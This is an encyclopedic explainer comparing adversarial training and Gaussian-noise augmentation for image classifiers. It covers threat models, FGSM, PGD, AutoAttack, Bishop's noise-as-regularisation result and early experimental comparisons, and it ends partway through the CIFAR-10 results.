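# Adversarial Training and Gaussian-Noise Augmentation: Two Ways to Make Neural Networks Robust

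## The two methods and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training and Gaussian-noise augmentation are two ways to train a neural network so that small changes to its input do not make its output wrong. In adversarial training, at each training step a search procedure looks for small changes to the inputs that make the current model fail, and the model then trains on the altered inputs. In Gaussian-noise augmentation, the developer adds random, normally distributed noise to the inputs without any search and trains the model on the noisy copies, which takes almost no extra computation. Researchers developed both methods mostly on image classifiers, where most of the vocabulary comes from, and later applied them to language models.

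### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel brightness values and returns one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The scores depend on the model's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, written as θ. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, or how fast the loss changes with each one, and moves every parameter a little in the direction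 that lowers the loss.

An attack uses the gradient of the loss, as training does. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, notes from a lecture by Aleksander Mądry at MIT). The attacker therefore needs the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value and shows how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

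An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the input gradient of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on the photograph and moved every pixel value by 0.007, up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative. This one-step method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The change is the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and people don't notice it. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. The cross-entropy loss for "panda" rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96,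 because at most 0.7% of the probability remained for that label.

Most experiments on images use one of three public datasets. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

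### What the attacker may do

No model can be defended against an attacker who may do anything, such as replace the panda with a real gibbon. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains only if the detector classifies a malicious program as harmless.

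For images, a perturbation budget ε usually limits how much the attacker can change the input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a successful attack on a correctly classified image x as any valid image at a distance of at most ε from x that the model puts in a wrong class. Researchers choose ε small enough that every image within that distance should have the same true label as x.

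The size of a perturbation δ is usually measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, max |δᵢ|, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness steps out of 255) and 0.5 in ℓ2. Each budget allows perturbations that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget, while an ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A defence against one attacker therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other.

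The noise level σ of Gaussian noise is the standard deviation of the random number added to each pixel value. The noise has no budget because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so an occasional pixel value changes a lot. The noise's total length is also large compared with that of an attacker's perturbations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a typical noise vector in n dimensions has length σ√n. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, this length is 5.54, eleven times the usual ℓ2 budget.

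Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and may only be able to send queries and read the output probabilities or labels. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, and a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even query the model. White-box tests are the norm in research because they permit the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues defend this choice with a principle from cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true.

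Critics of norm budgets point out that a slight rotation can exceed any customary budget without making a person misread the image, and that real attackers seldom care whether their changes are small. Carlini and colleagues grant that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited, but they keep it because it is precisely defined and because a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

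### The two objectives

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside that average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form, with roots in the robust optimisation of the statistician Abraham Wald. The developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

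> the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Gaussian-noise augmentation has a second average in the place of the maximum:

> the average over (x, y) of [ the average over random δ ~ N(0, σ²I) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here N(0, σ²I) denotes independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, present both expressions and trace the averaged one to a 1992 paper by Holmström and Koistinen. The inner maximum takes more computation than the inner average. A developer can estimate the average by drawing one new noise vector each time an image comes up in training, but the maximum requires a search, which in practice means repeated gradient steps on the image. Some developers also vary the noise level. Ford and colleagues draw a new σ for each image, uniformly between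 zero and an upper limit.

The loss under the worst perturbation can be far higher than the average loss under random perturbations of the same size. Suppose that near some CIFAR-10 image the loss is roughly linear, and that all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude g. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which raises it by 3,072 × εg. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The loss then typically changes by √3,072 × εg, about 55 × εg, and is as likely to fall as to rise. More generally, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014, zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the one an attacker would choose.

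Adversarial training deals with the worst case in this sense, and noise augmentation with the typical one. If the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss is small for every perturbation within the budget. If the inner average is small, most random perturbations do no harm, but a few harmful ones can remain, because rare failures barely affect an average. Random testing rarely finds them either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches with gradients is much more likely to find one.

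### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. It should be reported alongside any robustness figure, because a model can be stable without being accurate. A classifier that labels every image "frog" never changes its answer under attack, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images, since the ten classes are equally common. A real defence may also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and this loss may outweigh the benefit where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

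Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one within a stated budget. An image counts as misclassified if any perturbation within the budget causes an error. Since the attacker may also leave an image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy on images damaged in ways that occur in practice, without an attacker. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. To calculate a model's mean corruption error, they add up its error rates over the five severities of each type, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and average the results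 over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder types from dominating the average. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100. Other researchers report average accuracy on the damaged images.

Probabilistic robustness lies between the worst case and the average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for a single image as the probability that the model's answer stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. Robey and colleagues add a tolerance ρ and count an image as safe if at most a share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. Suppose 2% of random perturbations within the budget fool the model on a given image. Robust accuracy counts the image as a failure, the tolerance measure with ρ = 5% counts it as safe, and a plain average over noisy copies gives it 98% credit. The right measure depends on the use. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic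 Robustness in Deep Learning*, regards the probabilistic measure as the more practical one, which is plausible for a camera in bad weather, but it is the wrong measure against someone who will search for the 2%.

Ford and colleagues relate these measures through the error set, which is the set of all inputs a model gets wrong. Robust accuracy depends on how far a clean image is from the nearest point in this set, and accuracy under noise depends on what fraction of the noisy copies of that image fall inside it.

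### Why a robust accuracy is an upper bound

A robust accuracy of 60% can be interpreted only if the perturbation budget is known. At a budget of zero it would be ordinary clean accuracy, and at a budget large enough to turn any image into any other it would be impossible. Language models are more often evaluated by attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, which also can't be interpreted on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that these rates cannot be compared across threat models or attackers' objectives.

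Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget. Computing the true robust accuracy requires checking that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that this problem is NP-hard for norm budgets, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak, or that the defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking). The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a very cautious one, by proving that no perturbation within some distance, the certified radius,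 changes the prediction.

### AutoAttack

When each team chooses the attack used to test its own defence, a weak or badly tuned attack can make the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove this choice. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. These two versions adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget, check progress at set points, and, if the loss has not risen enough, halve the step and resume from the image with the highest loss so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident,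 the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stalls. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change the model's answers. The other version therefore uses a loss built from a ratio of differences between scores, which such multiplication leaves unchanged. It targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

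The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, rather than maximizing the loss within the budget. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed when gradient masking makes the other attacks fail.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that the previous ones failed to fool, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Robust accuracy can therefore be lower than it would be under any single attack. If two attacks each fool 40 out of 100 images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 20% under both.

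Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. A defence that passes may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. To help address this, RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, excludes models whose input gradients are generally zero, that make random choices at prediction time, or that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Standard attacks tend to give misleading results for such models. The maintainers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and the leaderboard also shows any robust accuracy they obtain that is lower than AutoAttack's. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

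## 1995 to 2016: training on random noise and on single-step attacks

### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Researchers trained networks on noisy inputs long before anyone knew of adversarial examples. They did so to reduce overfitting, in which a flexible network fits its training examples too closely, including their accidental features, and then does badly on new ones. If new random noise is added to an example each time it is presented, the network cannot fit the example's exact position. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe this "jitter" as an already common trick for improving generalisation. In effect, the network learns a blurred version of its target function. They warn that averaging out the noise requires presenting the data many more times.

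Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small amounts of noise do to the loss. His argument starts from a Taylor expansion. For a small perturbation δ of an input x,

> L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢδⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. Each δᵢ has mean zero, so the first-order term disappears. The noise on different inputs is independent, so δᵢδⱼ also averages to zero unless i = j, in which case its average is σ². This leaves

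> average of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

For a network with a single output f(x) and the squared error ½(f(x) − y)², each second derivative has two parts:

> ∂²L/∂xᵢ² = (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − y) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The first part is a squared slope and is never negative. The second part can be negative without limit, so a developer who added the whole expression to the loss might be minimising something that has no minimum. Webb had already reached this point in 1993. Bishop's main result was that the second part can go. The function that minimises the squared error outputs, at each x, the average of the labels that occur there, and small noise shifts this function only by an amount of order σ². Near the minimum, f(x) − y therefore averages out to almost nothing, and the noisy loss has the same minimiser, to order σ², as

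> L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The added term is a Tikhonov regulariser, a standard penalty on functions that are not smooth. Training on noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on steep slopes, and σ² sets the penalty's strength.

The equivalence requires small noise and a network flexible enough to come close to the ideal function. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) derives the same penalty from a different assumption, that the network fits its training points almost exactly, so that f(x) − y is close to zero at each of them. In both derivations, the penalty flattens the function around the training data and has no direct effect elsewhere.

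With cross-entropy and two classes, Bishop found a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. In terms of the score s from which the network computes f, the penalty for each input xᵢ is f(1 − f)(∂s/∂xᵢ)². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when f is 0.99, so the penalty on the slopes of s weakens as the network becomes more confident.

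Bishop proposed the formula as a practical replacement for noise. In a second 1995 paper, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, he recommended explicit penalties over noise for most applications. The sampling problem that Reed and colleagues had described gets worse with large inputs. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, replaced sampled Gaussian noise with an approximate formula for the network's average output. In most of their experiments, this made networks more robust to noise than adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the dataset.

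### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image classifiers fail on chosen changes far smaller than any random noise that causes errors. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network classify the image as l while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses a running estimate of the loss's curvature, and searched over the constant c. The method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks that had a different design or were trained on different data.

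Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise on MNIST. For one small network with two hidden layers, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with σ = 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" near ordinary images, which random sampling hardly ever finds. If so, training on random deformations is an inefficient way to correct a network's weaknesses, and training on examples found by a search should work better.

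They therefore kept a pool of adversarial examples found by the search, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones made against the current network, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These errors were measured on clean images because the aim was better generalisation. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the hidden layers' outputs as well as the input. L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for each example, which made larger experiments impractical.

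Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried several uses of noise against the same kind of attack on MNIST. If the pockets were tiny, a little noise at prediction time should move an adversarial image out of its pocket. Averaging a convolutional network's predictions over 20 runs, with noise of σ = 0.1 added to the input and every hidden layer, recovered only a little over 35% of the adversarial images. They concluded that the pockets are fairly large.

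A denoising autoencoder, a separate network that learns to turn noisy images back into clean ones, did much better at first. It cleaned each image before passing it to the classifier. An autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 cut the error on adversarial images made against the classifier alone from nearly 100% to between 5% and 12%, depending on the classifier. But an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can attack it and the classifier together as one larger network. With an autoencoder trained on adversarial images, new attacks on the combined convolutional network needed an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness in the version trained on Gaussian noise.

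They also added the noise during training, which is Gaussian-noise augmentation. For one network, training with input noise of σ = 0.1 raised the average distortion an attacker needed from 0.087 to 0.095, or about 9%. A direct penalty on the slopes of each layer, motivated by the link between small noise and slope penalties, raised it to 0.102. Clean error rose from 1.6% to 1.8% with the noise and to 2.0% with the penalty. Both methods improved robustness, as Bishop's formula would suggest, but only slightly.

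### The linear explanation and FGSM

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, and rejected the idea of scattered pockets. A linear score w·x with n weights becomes w·x + w·η when a perturbation η is added to the input. If each entry of η is at most ε in size, the score rises most when η = ε sign(w), which moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have average magnitude m, the increase is εmn. This increase grows with n while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

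A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With weights of +1 or −1 and ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by about 96, while a perturbation with random signs typically moves it by about 1.7, which is one standard deviation. The ratio is again √3,072, or about 55. A random draw will not match the aligned perturbation, because it would have to fall 55 standard deviations from the mean.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers deliberately keep them close to it, because near-linear networks are easier to train. Near a given image, the gradient of the loss then plays the role of w, and the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget is approximately

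> δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is FGSM. It takes one gradient computation per image, where L-BFGS takes many.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability grows as √d rather than d for d inputs, because developers usually start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d. With weights of 1/√3,072, the aligned perturbation in the example moves the score by 1.7 and the random one by 0.03, so the ratio between them is still 55.

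Two theoretical results make the same comparison in terms of distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image. They also found that the factor falls to √(d/m) when an attacker can search within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. In tests on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average measured distances were within 10% of this prediction.

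The linear explanation, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as generally accepted, is wrong if taken literally. Many networks are piecewise linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM copy do not lie on the same linear piece, and that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The weaker claim, that the gradient predicts most of the damage, has held up better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a close match between the average size of a network's input gradients and its measured vulnerability.

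### Training on attacks, with random noise as a control

Because FGSM was cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new attacks against the current network at every training step. Their loss mixes clean and adversarial images:

> α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They used α = 0.5 throughout and did not try other values.

Logistic regression shows what this does, because for a linear model FGSM finds the true worst case. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The clean loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and the quantity y(w·x + b), called the margin, is positive when the model is right. The worst perturbation within the budget lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

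> log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm. Once the margin is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, the loss is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however large the margin is. Weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong, and the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training set.

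Their main experiment used a maxout network, a near-linear design, on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A perturbation that large would be enormous on photographs, but people can still read black-and-white digits after it is applied. Adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error on clean images, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% in a larger version of the network.

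The researchers then ran two controls, training on random noise with the same maximum size as the attack instead of on the attack itself. This was the first direct comparison between training on attacks and training on noise.

| Perturbation used in training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random choice of +ε or −ε for each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
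| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The perturbations in the random-sign control have the same ℓ∞ norm and Euclidean length as those of FGSM. They differ only in their signs, and the choice of signs accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Much of the training on noise uses inputs that are no harder to classify than the originals, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among the noisy ones. The comparison is limited because it covers one small dataset, neither kind of noise was Gaussian, and the test attack was the one used in FGSM training, which favours that method.

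### A first-order and a second-order penalty

The expansion that Bishop used for noise also explains the gap in the table. For an attacker, the first-order term Σᵢ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ does not average out, because the attacker chooses the sign of every δᵢ to make its contribution positive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the result for small budgets:

> maximum of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget
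>
> maximum of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget

FGSM training with equal weight on clean and adversarial images therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁. The ℓ2 version has the same form as double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) presents an efficient way to train with gradient penalties without generating adversarial images, and treats several early forms of adversarial training as special cases.

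The attack penalty is proportional to ε and the noise penalty to σ², so for small perturbations the noise penalty is much smaller. For example, if a logistic regression on 3,072 inputs has weights of size 1/√3,072 and gives the correct label a probability of 90%, its clean loss is 0.105. An attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the margin by 1.74 and raises the loss to 0.490. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255, which has the same root-mean-square size per pixel, raises the average loss by about 0.00004. Even with σ = 0.25, the rise is about 0.003.

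Noise augmentation still reduces the network's gradients, which fits the small gain that Gu and Rigazio measured. A larger gain requires much larger noise, for which Bishop's approximation may no longer hold. For flat boundaries, an exact half-space formula applies instead. Both penalties also act only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks' gradients differed strikingly between training and test images, and they suspect that small gradients learned on the training data do not carry over well.

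### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of 0.3 in the loss. Training with a fixed perturbation size ε made the network robust only to attacks of that size, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16/255.

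They compared several kinds of perturbation for training, including noise with random signs and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of ε/2, cut off at ±ε. The second is close to Gaussian-noise augmentation. The table gives accuracy after 90,000 training steps. "Least likely class" is a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it does not use the true label.

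| Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| Truncated normal noise | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| One step towards least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 85.3% |

The network did slightly worse under attack when trained with either kind of noise than when trained with no perturbation. The MNIST result therefore held on a much larger problem, with noise that was nearly Gaussian. In the least-likely-class row, the training attack differed from the test attack.

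In the final ImageNet runs, training on the least-likely-class attack lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had seen an improvement on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which reduces errors when a network overfits a small dataset but worsened the fit on ImageNet, where even the best networks of the time made many mistakes on their own training images.

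In the last row of the table, the FGSM-trained network is more accurate under attack (85.3%) than on clean images (74.9%), which means that the attack is defective. In a longer run, its accuracy was 88.7% under FGSM and 76.6% on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in one simple, predictable step, so the pattern it adds to the image carries information about the label. A network that sees enough of these patterns in training can learn to identify the label from them.

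Two observations support this account. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also with multi-step attacks, whose output is more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of 2014. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack had used the true label but wrongly when it had not. At ε = 0.3 they found 79 such cases among 10,000 test images, too few to have been noticed at the time or to account for the fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

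Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate defences. For training, they recommended one-step attacks towards the least likely class or a random class. Models trained on these attacks had good accuracy under the other one-step attacks they tried, but almost no protection against attacks that take many small steps.

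## 2017 and 2018: training against multi-step attacks

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks on multi-step attacks instead of one-step ones. On small images, this gave the first substantial robustness to multi-step attacks.

The min-max objective covers every perturbation within the budget, however an attacker finds it. This guarantee is only as good as the search for the inner maximum during training, so most of the work went into that search.

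### The attack and the training loop

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. The pixel may take values from 112 to 128. If it is at 127 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface.

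The attack starts from x⁰, a uniformly random point within the budget, rather than from the original image. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's signs.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Training then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
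3. Hold the parameters fixed and take seven PGD steps on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
5. Update the parameters and go on to the next batch.

The loss uses only adversarial images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed clean and adversarial images equally. One random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one each time it comes up in training. The method's main drawback is the extra computation, since each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

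### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and changes when they do. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the budget. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

> ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

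The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, compute the ordinary gradient there and ignore how the perturbation would move.

The theorem requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in the parameters. Most image networks don't meet this condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, while PGD finds only a local one. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst loss in that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states more plainly that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its results.

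The third condition is that only one perturbation attains the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary without this condition, which stated that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To see how the corollary can fail, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the attacker has two perturbations, with losses 1 + a + b and 1 − 2a + b. At a = b = 0, both losses equal 1. The gradient for the first perturbation is (1, 1), so a step of size t against it sets both parameters to −t. The first loss falls to 1 − 2t, but the second rises to 1 + t, so the worst-case loss rises however small t is. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

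Exact ties may be rare in practice, but a step of ordinary size can have the same effect when there are near-ties. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update that takes several maximisers into account. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But they also report that plain PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling layer, and that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental.

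### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so a gradient search could end at a poor local maximum. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For a given image and network, the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The loss also levelled off after a few steps.

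The runs ended at different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Halfway between two maxima, the loss was lower by a constant factor but still considerably higher than at a random point. An image therefore has many separate adversarial perturbations of about equal strength, and one PGD run finds one about as good as the rest.

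From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They acknowledged that random restarts might miss isolated higher maxima, and compared their approach to modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computation rather than against all conceivable ones.

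### Results on CIFAR-10

The main network was a residual network, a standard deep design, with layers ten times wider than usual. The table shows its test accuracy after three kinds of training, with attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

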